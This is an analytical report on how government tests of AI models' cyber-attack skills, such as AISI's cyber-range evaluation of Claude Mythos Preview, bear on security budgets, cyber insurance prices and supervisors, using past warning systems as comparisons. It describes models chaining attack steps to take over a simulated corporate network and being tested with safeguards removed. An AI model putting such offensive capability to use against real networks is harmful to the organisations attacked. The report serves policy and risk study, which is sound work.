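# How government tests of AI models affect company security spending, cyber insurance and supervisors' expectations

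## From a government test to a company's budget and premium

Since 2023, government bodies in several countries have tested how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks, and some publish the results. Companies can use these results when they set security budgets, insurers when they price cyber insurance, and financial supervisors when they decide what to ask of banks and insurers. It is unclear how much each group does so, and whether the response fits the size of the threat. Answering these questions takes some knowledge of how evaluators test AI models and how insurers set prices.

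### What a capability evaluation is

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. To test cyber attack skills, the evaluator gives the model a target system, software tools and a limit on computation, then records how far it gets. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two formats. In a capture-the-flag task, which isolates a particular skill, the model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must chain many attack steps. One AISI range has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview, from the US developer Anthropic, was the first model to finish it.

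The score depends heavily on the set-up. AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text in which models read and write) in each attempt at the range, and its performance was still improving at that limit. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended company. A score of this kind also doesn't show how many criminals have the model, whom they will attack, or what a break-in will cost, all of which an insurer needs to know.

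AISI publishes many of its results, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency and public understanding as reasons. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center had also stopped publishing its research and that its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of the British institute's.

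An executive order of June 2026 directed a third body, the US National Security Agency, to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the developers may or may not learn the results. Other countries have smaller or newer programmes. AISI has agreements to work with Australia's AI Safety Institute and with Germany, and it belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in 2026.

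Developers also test their own models, usually before governments do. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that internal testing had shown Mythos Preview combining separate flaws into complete attacks. That ability was a main reason the company limited access to selected partners through Project Glasswing. A developer's test can therefore have large consequences before any government has commented. The weakness of such tests is that the company either does the evaluation itself or chooses who does. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complains that AI safety claims still rest entirely on these two kinds of test.

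Government evaluators have some practical advantages. AISI has run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it can compare different companies' models directly, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes in *That Mythos Moment*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which shows what the model can do if someone defeats its protections. A government can also keep its questions private, which helps because models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them, as Max Fenkell of the testing company Scale AI told FedScoop in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). However, CAISI's independence is limited because it gets early access to unreleased models through agreements with the companies it evaluates.

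### What cyber insurance covers and how insurers price it

Cyber insurance pays for losses from attacks on computer systems and data. *Cyber Insurance*, from the US insurance regulators' association (NAIC), divides it into two types. First-party cover pays the policyholder's own costs, such as breach investigation, data restoration, extortion, and income lost while systems are down. Third-party cover pays claims that customers or others bring against the policyholder. The market is small by insurance standards. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects worldwide premiums of $16.4 billion for 2026.

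Policies usually last a year, and before each renewal an underwriter reviews the company again to decide whether to insure it and at what price. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) lists the usual inputs as industry, size, revenue and answers to a security questionnaire. Those answers can be poor. For example, a company may be unable to separate its annual spending on IT security from the rest of its IT budget. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) found that most insurers struggle to assess cyber risk because they see little of their clients' internal systems. AISI's findings apply most clearly to weakly defended networks, so an insurer that believes them may still not know which of its customers they concern.

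In outline, the price of a policy is

*premium = expected loss + expenses + a charge for capital*

Expected loss is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average cost. Expenses include staff and brokers' commission. The capital charge pays investors for the money held to cover claims in a very bad year. If a company has a 2% chance of a claim in a given year and the average claim is £200,000, the expected loss is 0.02 × £200,000 = £4,000.

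Insurers check the whole calculation with the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums earned. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts typical targets between 40% and 60%. At 50%, the company in the example pays a premium of £8,000, half of which covers expenses and capital. Margins vary a good deal, and *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) assumes, for illustration, a margin of 40% on top of expected loss, which would make the premium £5,600.

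If the chance of a claim doubles to 4%, the expected loss rises to £8,000. If expenses and capital stay at £4,000, the premium rises by half to £12,000. If the insurer instead keeps its 50% loss ratio, the premium doubles to £16,000. Either premium is defensible, depending on whether the new threat also makes a very bad year more likely.

But a model that doubles an attacker's chance of success does not necessarily double the chance of a claim. In an invented example, one attack in ten uses the model and the other nine are unchanged. The yearly chance of a claim then rises from 2% to 2.2%, and the expected loss rises by £400. A startling test score can therefore warrant only a modest change in price.

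Averages also don't show the risk insurers fear most, accumulation risk, which is the chance that one event causes losses at many insured companies at once. If an insurer has 1,000 policies like the one above and claims arise independently, it expects about 20 claims a year, costing £4 million, and rarely sees as many as 40. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Accumulation* (2021) uses an example in which one technology provider has a fifth of the market. If a fifth of the insurer's policyholders depended on one such provider, a successful attack on it could bring 200 claims at once and cost £40 million, ten times the expected annual cost. Past data help little in estimating such losses because the targets and methods of attacks keep changing. When several modelling firms estimated losses for the same 46 US companies in 2019, their results differed significantly.

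Insurers pass much of this risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Reinsurance Issues* (2021) cited an estimate that 40% of cyber premium went to reinsurers, compared with 10% to 15% in older lines such as property. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* says reinsurers set underwriting standards and influence prices across the market. If a government test changes the minds of a few reinsurers, it can therefore affect a company whose own insurer ignored the test.

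Insurance also weakens buyers' incentive to take care, because someone else bears the loss. This is called moral hazard. If a £1,000 security control halves the 2% chance of a claim, it saves £2,000 of expected loss. A company with full cover and a fixed premium keeps none of that saving, so it has little reason to buy the control. Insurers respond by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, refusing cover to companies without certain controls, or adjusting the price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. The full discount on an £8,000 premium would save the company £2,000, enough to make the control worthwhile again.

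Actual prices can differ considerably from these sums. In a soft market, insurers compete for business, so prices fall and terms loosen; in a hard market, the reverse happens. S&P Global Ratings found that cyber rates fell for several consecutive quarters up to 2026 even as threats grew, and attributed this to plentiful capacity and intense competition.

### Three routes, and how they cross

A test result can directly affect a company's security spending. AISI ended its evaluation of Mythos Preview by advising organisations on security updates, access controls and logging, and pointed them to Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme for basic protection. A security chief could cite the evaluation when asking the board for money.

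Government tests can affect cyber insurance through its prices and terms. *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, Weiss's article in the Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine, described AISI's results and suggested that actuaries might revisit their assumptions about how often claims occur. In the formula, that assumption is the 2%. An insurer could also keep the price the same and add an exclusion, lower the limit or ask a new question at renewal.

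The third route is supervisory expectation, which is what a regulator says it will look for when judging firms under existing rules. A supervisor convinced by a test can tell banks to patch faster without new regulation, and a bank that ignores this can expect difficult questions at its next review.

These routes affect one another. A supervisor might name a control, such as prompt repair of every flaw in the KEV catalogue, the US government's public list of software flaws that attackers have used. An insurer might then add the control to its questionnaire, and a company that no supervisor oversees might adopt it to keep its cover. Pain and Romanosky recommend a similar arrangement, in which insurers and governments would agree on common standards of basic security that determine who is eligible for insurance. Counting the supervisor's letter, the insurer's question and the company's spending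 as separate reactions to a test could overstate the response, because each may have prompted the next.

### Too much or too little

Overreaction means spending or pricing above what the evidence warrants, and complacency means spending or pricing below it. The usual economic yardstick is to add protection until the next pound spent saves only a pound of harm. Take a control that costs £3,000 a year and halves the chance of a claim. At a 2% chance it saves £2,000 and is a poor buy. At 4% it saves £4,000 and is a good one. A company that buys it on evidence for 2.2% has overreacted, and one that refuses it on good evidence for 4% is complacent. (A real company would count its uninsured losses as well, which makes protection somewhat more valuable than these sums suggest.)

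The comparison is with the evidence available at the time, so a year with few incidents does not prove that the worriers were wrong. The official estimate is not always the right benchmark either. Trout recounts how US nuclear insurers set premiums as if a serious accident would happen once in 400 reactor-years, when a government-commissioned study had said once in 20,000. Judged by the study, the insurers were overreacting, but a 1992 review of the accident record found their figure more accurate.

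Pain and Romanosky cite an estimate that simple measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, could have prevented more than 94% of data breaches in 2024. If many companies were already spending too little on security, a jump in budgets after an AI test may be overdue spending.

### Why timing does not settle the cause

If a company's security budget or insurance premium changes after a government test is published, the cause may instead be the developer's own announcement, press coverage or real attacks, which tend to happen at about the same time. Governments also choose to test the models they expect to be most capable, so a new model can lead to both the test and the concern about AI risks.

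The events of April 2026 show how hard it is to separate the effect of a government test from that of a company's announcement. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Stephenson Harwood, within days the Bank of England and other British authorities had begun urgent discussions, and senior US officials had reportedly called in the heads of major banks. Anthropic's announcement seems to have triggered this response, and AISI's evaluation seems to have given governments the independent check they wanted afterwards. This is not certain, because AISI had early access to the model and officials may have known its findings before the public did.

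Insurance prices are even harder to interpret. Many policies that renewed in March 2026 will not be repriced until March 2027, and much else will have happened by then. Specialists still explain the last big price rise, in the early 2020s, in different ways. Weiss attributes it to ransomware, while Trout treats the losses behind it largely as a side effect of the pandemic, when the rush to remote work created new weaknesses. The two accounts overlap, but they would lead an insurer to watch for different things. Real attacks do not reliably change prices either. NotPetya, a destructive attack in 2017, cost insurers about $3 billion, but premiums stayed stable through 2019.

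A board paper that cites AISI's range result is better evidence of the test's influence than a budget increase in May. Comparing reactions to different models also helps. Within weeks of Mythos Preview, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its ranges, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records the sceptics' point that the two models were level on several cyber benchmarks. Only Mythos Preview came with its developer's warning that it was too dangerous for general release. If companies and supervisors reacted far more strongly to Mythos Preview, the warning and the headlines probably influenced them more than the score did, though the second result was also less of a surprise.

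## Official warnings and published tests before AI, 2002 to 2023

Governments and expert bodies warned companies about rare and expensive events long before anyone tested AI models for cyber skills. Some warnings changed behaviour within days, while others were ridiculed. Four cases cover much of this range: the US terror alerts of 2002 to 2011, the London insurance market's list of dangerous waters, the 2009 stress test of American banks, and the cyber warnings and insurance exclusions of 2022 and 2023. To judge the response to any of them, readers need some idea of when a warning is worth acting on.

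### The cost-loss rule

The standard answer, which meteorologists call the cost-loss rule, is to act when

*chance of harm > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided*

Suppose a company can spend £50,000 on emergency patching and extra monitoring to prevent an attack that would cost it £1 million. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of attack is above 5% (£50,000 ÷ £1 million). At 4%, the expected saving is £40,000, which is less than the measures cost, while at 6% it is £60,000. Security measures often prevent only part of the loss. If these measures prevented half of it, the threshold would double to 10%. Costs and losses differ between companies, so the same warning can justify spending at one company but not at another.

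A warning helps if it moves the recipient's estimate across the threshold. The political scientists Shapiro and Cohen, in *Color Bind* (2007), worked out what this takes with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

*P(attack, given an alert) = P(alert, given an attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alert)*

The last term includes false alerts as well as true ones. In an invented example, a company thinks it has a 2% chance of being attacked this month. It expects the government to warn of 80% of real attacks and to raise a false alarm in 10% of quiet months. The chance of an alert is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 11.4%, and the chance of an attack, given an alert, is 1.6% ÷ 11.4%, or about 14%. This is well above 5%, so the company should act. If it expects false alarms in 40% of quiet months, the same alert raises its estimate only to about 4%, and it should do nothing.

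Shapiro and Cohen then divide the result by the number of possible targets. If the 14% is the chance that one of ten similar companies will be attacked, each company's chance is 1.4%, and the alert no longer justifies the spending. A government can therefore make a warning more persuasive by earning trust or by narrowing the list of targets.

The rule also allows for many false alarms. With a threshold of 5%, acting on every warning pays for itself as long as more than one in 20 is true.

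### The colour-coded terror alerts

In March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks, the White House announced the Homeland Security Advisory System, which had five levels from green (low risk) to red (severe). The system bound only federal agencies. States, cities and companies could ignore it, much as they can ignore an AISI evaluation, so the government had to persuade them that protection was worth the cost. Shapiro and Cohen judged that the system failed because it gave people too little information to act on and had no way to earn the trust that might have made up for the lack of information.

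The level never fell below yellow between 2002 and mid-2007, and the government raised it to orange eight times. The presidential directive that created the system did not define "high" or "severe" risk. An advisory issued with the orange alert of May 2003 named nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, railways, bridges and financial institutions as possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. With so many targets, hardly any company could conclude that its risk had crossed the threshold. The Transparency Policy Project found most alerts too vague to give business managers a reason to act.

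In polls from 2003, 73% of Americans could identify the current alert level, but only 9% reported changing their daily routine because of the alerts. Local officials also responded less over time. Phoenix put its police on 12-hour shifts for the first orange alert, in September 2002, but took no similar steps for later ones.

Politics also damaged the alert system. In February 2003 the Bush administration lowered the threat level from orange to yellow so that it could raise it back to orange, rather than to red, when the Iraq war began. By August 2004, 38% of likely voters believed that the government might be using the alerts for political reasons. After the London bombings of July 2005, the Department of Homeland Security raised the level for public transport, although its secretary said there was no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. The department's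 guidelines, tightened in 2003, called for that kind of evidence.

Shapiro and Cohen make a stronger case that the alerts were vague than that officials stopped responding because they lost trust. Their evidence for the loss of trust comes largely from interviews, planning documents and individual cities. Phoenix may have learned that the extra shifts cost more than they were worth. It is also unclear how many attacks the alerts deterred. To outsiders, an alert that prevents an attack looks like a false alarm, so even a successful system loses credibility unless officials can prove that it worked. Capability evaluations have an advantage here because another tester with access to the model can check the result without waiting for an attack.

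Shapiro and Cohen proposed negotiating specific measures with states and industry in advance, along with the standard of intelligence that would trigger each one. If the government then asked a chemical plant to double its guards, the plant's managers would know roughly how serious the evidence was without seeing it.

An official task force later found that the colour-coded terrorism alerts met with indifference at best and, at worst, "a disturbing lack of public confidence" (quoted in Security Debrief). In April 2011 the government replaced them with the National Terrorism Advisory System, whose alerts describe a threat, recommend steps and carry an expiry date. Grossman's 2015 Stanford thesis, *The Problem of Warning*, found that officials had not issued any alerts under the new system.

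### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Four years without a warning might reflect fewer threats, or officials' fear that false alarms would lead people to ignore later warnings. The best evidence on whether that fear is justified comes from tornadoes, because the US National Weather Service records both its warnings and the tornadoes that follow. Researchers can therefore calculate a false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, which is about three in four nationally.

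*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. False alarms mattered about as much as the amount of advance warning. Simmons and Sutter inferred that the Weather Service could not save lives by detecting more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

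This finding is serious but indirect, because casualty records don't show who took shelter. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked households within a month of each event what they had done. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action. It did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, which is strange because the cry-wolf theory says that people stop responding because they come to expect false alarms.

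However, Trainor and colleagues note that much of the earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no cry-wolf effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, where false alarms are especially frequent. In the respondents' counties, an average of about 87% of tornado warnings were false, and roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. Neither the actual share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely also notice more of the false ones.

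In an experiment on freezing weather, participants who received more false alarms trusted the warnings less and made worse decisions, according to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance more than reducing false alarms did. Lim and colleagues count the same experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because reducing false alarms did not significantly raise compliance.

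False alarms probably do some harm, though less reliably than forecasters fear. They also take up people's time, even if everyone keeps heeding the warnings. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimated that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under county-wide warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year. A security team similarly loses time if it works through a weekend after each alarming AI result, and it usually has to act without the kind of probability that helped in the experiment.

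### Listed areas, where the contract decides who responds

Shipowners have less freedom to ignore a warning. The Joint War Committee, whose members come from Lloyd's and other London insurers, lists waters where ships face a higher risk of war, piracy and terrorism. The committee is not a government body, but its list affects prices in a way that no colour alert did.

A shipowner buys an annual war-risk policy, usually for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Underwriters may, but need not, charge an additional premium each time the ship passes through a listed area, according to Lloyd's List. When an area is newly listed, typical wordings allow them to give seven days' notice of cancellation and then charge the extra premium, according to Insurance Insider's *Sudan listed as high-risk area for marine underwriters by Joint War Committee*. The Swedish Club, for example, excludes listed areas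 from its otherwise worldwide cover, requires members to report a voyage there before it begins, and quotes a premium when they do, according to its *List of Areas of Perceived Enhanced Risk* (2026).

The committee leaves rates to individual negotiation. It said so in 2022 when it listed Russian and Ukrainian waters in the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov, according to Life Insurance International. Insurers usually express the additional premium as a percentage of the value of the ship's hull and machinery, according to Argus Media.

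A March 2026 listing, more recent than the other cases here, shows how quickly prices can move. The Joint War Committee met on 2 March, after the United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran, and the next day its *JWC Listed Areas* (2026) added Bahrain, Djibouti, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar. Marine Link reported that war-risk premiums in the Gulf had risen fivefold from a week earlier, before the strikes. According to S&P Global, premiums for seven days' cover reached around 2.5% of hull value, then fell to about 1% by 27 March, or from $2.5 million to $1 million for a tanker worth $100 million.

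The list explains only part of this. It seems to determine which voyages underwriters can reprice, while events and competition determine the price. The airstrikes came before both the listing and the fivefold rise, and underwriters would have known about the war without the listing. Premiums then fell by more than half while the five countries were still on the list. The Joint War Committee next changed the list in a circular of 29 July, which removed Pakistan but none of the five. S&P Global reported that the rate in the Red Sea also fell, from 0.5% to about 0.2%, after the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025, although the southern part remained listed.

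The list defines areas precisely. The March 2026 circular used coordinates to define the danger zone and set its Red Sea limit at 18°N, which the July circular moved north to 25.5°N. Listings have no expiry date, however. The Joint War Committee's *Hull War, Piracy, Terrorism and Related Perils Listed Areas* (2015), the first revision in two and a half years, removed Bahrain. A cautious committee can leave an area on the list long after the danger has passed, but this does limited harm because underwriters remain free to charge little or nothing extra.

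### What investors learned from the 2009 stress test

The closest precedent for a published AI evaluation is the test that US bank supervisors ran during the financial crisis. They applied common assumptions to named institutions, and the government published the results. The Federal Reserve Board's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) explains that supervisors normally keep such findings confidential, but made an exception to reduce uncertainty and restore confidence.

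The test covered the 19 largest US bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Each bank estimated its losses and income for 2009 and 2010 in two scenarios, one close to the consensus forecast and one considerably worse. Supervisors challenged the estimates and produced their own. They then calculated how much more capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) each bank would need to finish 2010 above set minimums in the worse scenario. One minimum was common equity of 4% of risk-weighted assets.

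In that scenario the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion. Nine already had enough capital. The other ten had a combined gap of $185 billion at the end of 2008, but asset sales, changes to their capital and better earnings had cut it to $74.6 billion by the time the results came out on 7 May 2009. The ten banks had 30 days to write a plan and until early November to carry it out, and could apply for government capital if private investors would not provide it. The Federal Reserve Board (2009) announced that all ten except GMAC, a car-finance company, had filled their gaps by the deadline. Together the ten had added more than $77 billion of common equity.

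So the banks did what the test required. Whether it also told investors anything new is a separate question, which Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, set out to answer with an event study. This method estimates how a share normally moves with the market, then looks for unusual movements when news arrives:

*abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)*

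Here α and β describe the share's usual behaviour. The researchers estimated them from the year to June 2007, before the crisis. They then added up the abnormal returns over three days around each of four events in 2009: the announcement of the test, a clarification of its consequences in late February, the publication of its methods, and the results. GMAC had no publicly traded shares, which left 18 banks.

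The announcement and the methods had little effect on the tested banks' shares, but the clarification had a large effect. Over those three days the Treasury published the terms on which it would supply capital, and the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that the government would not use the results as grounds for nationalizing banks. Shares rose sharply at the banks later found to have gaps and hardly moved at the others. Investors had evidently worked out which banks were weak more than two months before the government named them. The cost of insuring those banks' debt against default also fell, which suggests that investors were partly relieved about nationalization, since the terms of the capital programme mattered mainly to shareholders.

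When the results came out, shares in the banks with capital gaps rose again. Morgan (2011) recalled in *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* that this surprised the researchers, who had expected a capital shortage to be bad news. The shares probably rose because investors had feared worse. The consensus forecast for the total gap was $100 billion to $200 billion, and the actual figure was $75 billion.

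To check this, the researchers estimated the gap investors had expected at each bank from how its shares reacted to the February clarification, reasoning that Bernanke's reassurance mattered only to banks that investors already thought were short of capital. The announced gap alone explained almost none of the differences between banks' returns. After adjusting for the expected gap, the model explained at least 62% of them, and a larger gap went with a lower return. Peristiani and colleagues concluded that investors already knew which banks had gaps, and learned from the government how big the gaps were.

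That conclusion depends on data from 18 banks and an indirect measure of expectations. The researchers also worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that ran the test. Still, an academic journal published the study as *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014). Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found that later disclosures also moved share prices and increased trading, with larger effects at riskier banks. They saw no sign that official results discouraged private research, and more equity analysts followed the banks after disclosure began.

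Two details matter for AI evaluations. Investors reacted strongly when they learned what the government would do with the results, before any results existed. The gap also shrank by $110 billion before publication, which Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner attributed partly to banks raising capital in anticipation. Measuring the test's effect only from the day of publication would miss that reduction.

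### Shields Up and the state-backed attack exclusions

In February 2022, as Russia prepared to invade Ukraine, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, began a campaign called Shields Up. The agency told every American organisation to prepare for disruptive cyber attacks, but acknowledged that it knew of no specific, credible threat to the United States. By Shapiro and Cohen's reasoning, this warning was a weak signal because it covered millions of possible targets.

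But CISA avoided one of the main faults of the colour alerts by telling organisations what to do. It advised them to require multi-factor authentication, test their backups, report suspicious activity sooner, and patch software promptly, starting with the flaws in its KEV catalogue. Many of these steps are cheap and useful in any year, so they are worth taking even when the chance of an attack is very low. A £2,000 measure that would prevent a £1 million loss is justified if the chance of that loss is at least 0.2%. A vague warning can therefore be a good enough reason for a company to test its backups, even if it doesn't justify £50,000 of emergency work.

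The campaign had no end date, and by June 2022 CISA's director, Jen Easterly, was describing the raised state of alert as the new normal. The campaign's effect on spending is hard to isolate because the invasion, an attack on the satellite company Viasat and a public warning from President Biden all came within about five weeks. The feared wave of destructive Russian attacks on American companies did not come, and nobody outside the Russian government can say how far improved defences were the reason.

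Insurers worried about the same kind of attack, but responded by changing their contracts. In August 2022 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its underwriters to exclude certain state-backed cyber attacks from all standalone cyber policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023. At a minimum, the exclusion had to cover attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Lloyd's was concerned about accumulation risk, since one such attack could cost more than the market could pay. Older war exclusions had also proved unreliable. In December 2021 a New Jersey judge ruled that property insurers could not use an exclusion written with conventional warfare in mind to reject the drug company Merck's claim for $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya attack.

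An exclusion for state-backed attacks needs a method for deciding who was behind an attack, and Lloyd's required its underwriters to agree on one with their customers. In November 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association, the underwriters' trade body, had published model clauses that gave most weight to whether the government of the country where the affected computers were located had blamed another state. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible. If the government took too long or never decided, the insurer had to prove with other evidence that a state was behind the attack. In early 2023 the association added versions without the wording on attribution, so not every policy depends on a government's decision.

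Where a policy does include such wording, an official statement can decide whether the insurer pays. That statement may take a long time, as with NotPetya, which Britain and the United States publicly blamed on the Russian military in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Ministers also have diplomatic reasons to name a state or stay silent that have nothing to do with whether an insurance claim is valid. Unlike a terror alert or a listed area, attribution comes too late to help anyone prepare. The exclusion can still affect security spending beforehand, because a company that knows it has no cover for a severe state-backed attack has more to gain from preventing one.

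### How the four cases compare

The last case has two parts, a warning and a contract term, which the table shows separately.

| | How specific? | Named action? | Expiry date? | Contract or rule that uses it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-coded alerts | Usually nationwide; a few covered particular sectors or buildings | Little of use to businesses | None | A directive that bound federal agencies only |
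| Listed areas | Named countries and exact sea boundaries | Report the voyage and pay any extra premium | None; the committee revises the list | War-risk insurance policies |
| 2009 stress test | A dollar figure for each bank | Raise that amount of capital | Deadline in November 2009 | Bank supervision, with government capital available |
| Shields Up | Every US organisation | Yes, a list of security measures | None | None for most private companies |
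| State-backed attack exclusions | One attack, after it has happened | None | Lasts as long as the policy | The cyber policy itself |

Banks and shipping insurers responded most clearly, and for both, a rule or contract already settled what would follow from the signal. Four hand-picked cases cannot prove that this explains the clearer response. Banks in 2009 and shipowners in the Gulf also faced an obvious emergency, which most American businesses did not when the alert level went to orange. Specific information alone may still be enough when the threat directly concerns the people being warned. The alert of August 2004, for example, named the Prudential building in Newark and the Washington headquarters of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, so managers there had little reason to think it was meant for someone else.

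AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview most resembles Shields Up, because both gave every organisation general advice that had no expiry date and that no rule required them to follow.

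## The US list of exploited software flaws and how companies used it, 2021 to 2026

Shields Up urged companies to patch the flaws listed in the KEV catalogue, which is much more specific than the campaign was. Each entry gives a product, a flaw, a remedy and a date by which US federal agencies must apply it. Private companies can read the same entries but don't have to meet the dates. Security firms can scan the internet for unpatched software, so there is far better evidence of how companies responded to the catalogue than to the terror alerts.

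### Why CISA started the list

Researchers and software makers report tens of thousands of new flaws every year, many more than a typical company can fix promptly. Each flaw gets an identifier, called a CVE number, and usually a severity score out of 10. The score reflects how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much damage could follow, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. In November 2021, CISA created its catalogue of exploited flaws with *BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive that federal civilian agencies must follow. *BOD 22-01* states that attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws, so a security team that patched at random would mostly fix flaws that attackers had not used.

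Sorting flaws by severity doesn't solve the problem, because many rated critical are so complex that they have been exploited only in laboratories, while attackers often combine lesser flaws, using one to get in and another to gain more control. Of the flaws attackers exploited, they were using 42% on the day of disclosure, half within two days and 75% within 28 days. Under the cost-loss rule, evidence of exploitation can justify an urgent patch where a high severity score alone would not.

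CISA lists a flaw if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the software's maker. The evidence comes from security firms, researchers, other governments, paid intelligence services and CISA's own investigations. Failed attacks count as exploitation, but scanning and simple demonstrations do not, according to *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a study for the security-ratings firm Bitsight. By that standard, an AI model's success in a government test would not get a flaw listed.

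Agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw if its CVE number dated from 2021 or later, and six months if it was older, though CISA could change these defaults. The directive covered federal systems on agency premises and those run by contractors and cloud companies, but not national security systems or certain Defense Department and intelligence agency systems. CISA gave no waivers, so an agency that could not fix a product in time had to take it off the network. In June 2026 CISA replaced the directive with BOD 26-04, which keeps a flaw's inclusion in the catalogue as one of four factors that set the deadline, according to the security company CrowdStrike.

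For example, CISA added CVE-2010-4344 to its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* on 25 March 2022. This flaw in old versions of Exim, a program that handles email on servers, lets a remote attacker run code on the server during an email session. CISA gave agencies until 15 April, 21 days later, to find any old copies of Exim, apply the maker's updates and report that they had done so, or else isolate the servers. The default for such an old flaw was six months, but Edwards found that CISA had switched to three-week deadlines for most new entries at about that time. Companies running Exim had no deadline, and they could not conclude from the listing that attacks were under way that spring, because CISA also lists old flaws on the basis of past exploitation.

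### What Bitsight found in 2023

Edwards studied about 1.4 million organisations worldwide during 2023, using Bitsight's scans of the whole internet. The scans could detect 7,772 flaws, including 195 from the catalogue, about a fifth of its entries at the time. They covered only systems that face the internet, and only flaws that Bitsight could identify without breaking in, so they missed most software on employees' laptops. Even so, 35% of the organisations had at least one listed flaw at some point in the year.

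Many organisations had still not fixed their flaws when the study ended, so a simple average of repair times would have left out the slowest. Edwards instead used the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive:

*share still unfixed = (1 − fixes ÷ cases observed in period 1) × (1 − fixes ÷ cases observed in period 2) × …*

Suppose Bitsight is tracking 100 organisations with the same flaw. Ten fix it in the first month, after which Bitsight can no longer observe ten others. If eight of the remaining 80 fix it in the second month, the estimated share still unfixed is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The ten that dropped out are included in the first month's calculation but not the second's.

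By this method, organisations took 174 days to fix half of the listed flaws that Bitsight detected, compared with 621 days for flaws outside the catalogue. Both periods start on the day Bitsight first detected the flaw, not the day CISA listed it.

Organisations fixed about 40% of the listed flaws by CISA's deadline. The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others* reported this as 40% of organisations, but Edwards counted detected flaws, and one organisation could fix some on time and others late. Federal agencies fixed 53.6% of critical flaws with a one-week deadline on time, compared with 34.2% for organisations that the directive did not bind. Across all deadlines, the agencies' rate was about 15 percentage points, or 63%, higher than everyone else's.

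The deadline figures probably somewhat understate how often organisations fixed flaws on time. Bitsight's data include 16 listed flaws that no organisation fixed by the deadline. Bitsight could not detect one of these, a 2020 flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software, until September 2023, so its data on that flaw cover only organisations that still had not fixed it by then.

### Whether listing caused the faster repairs

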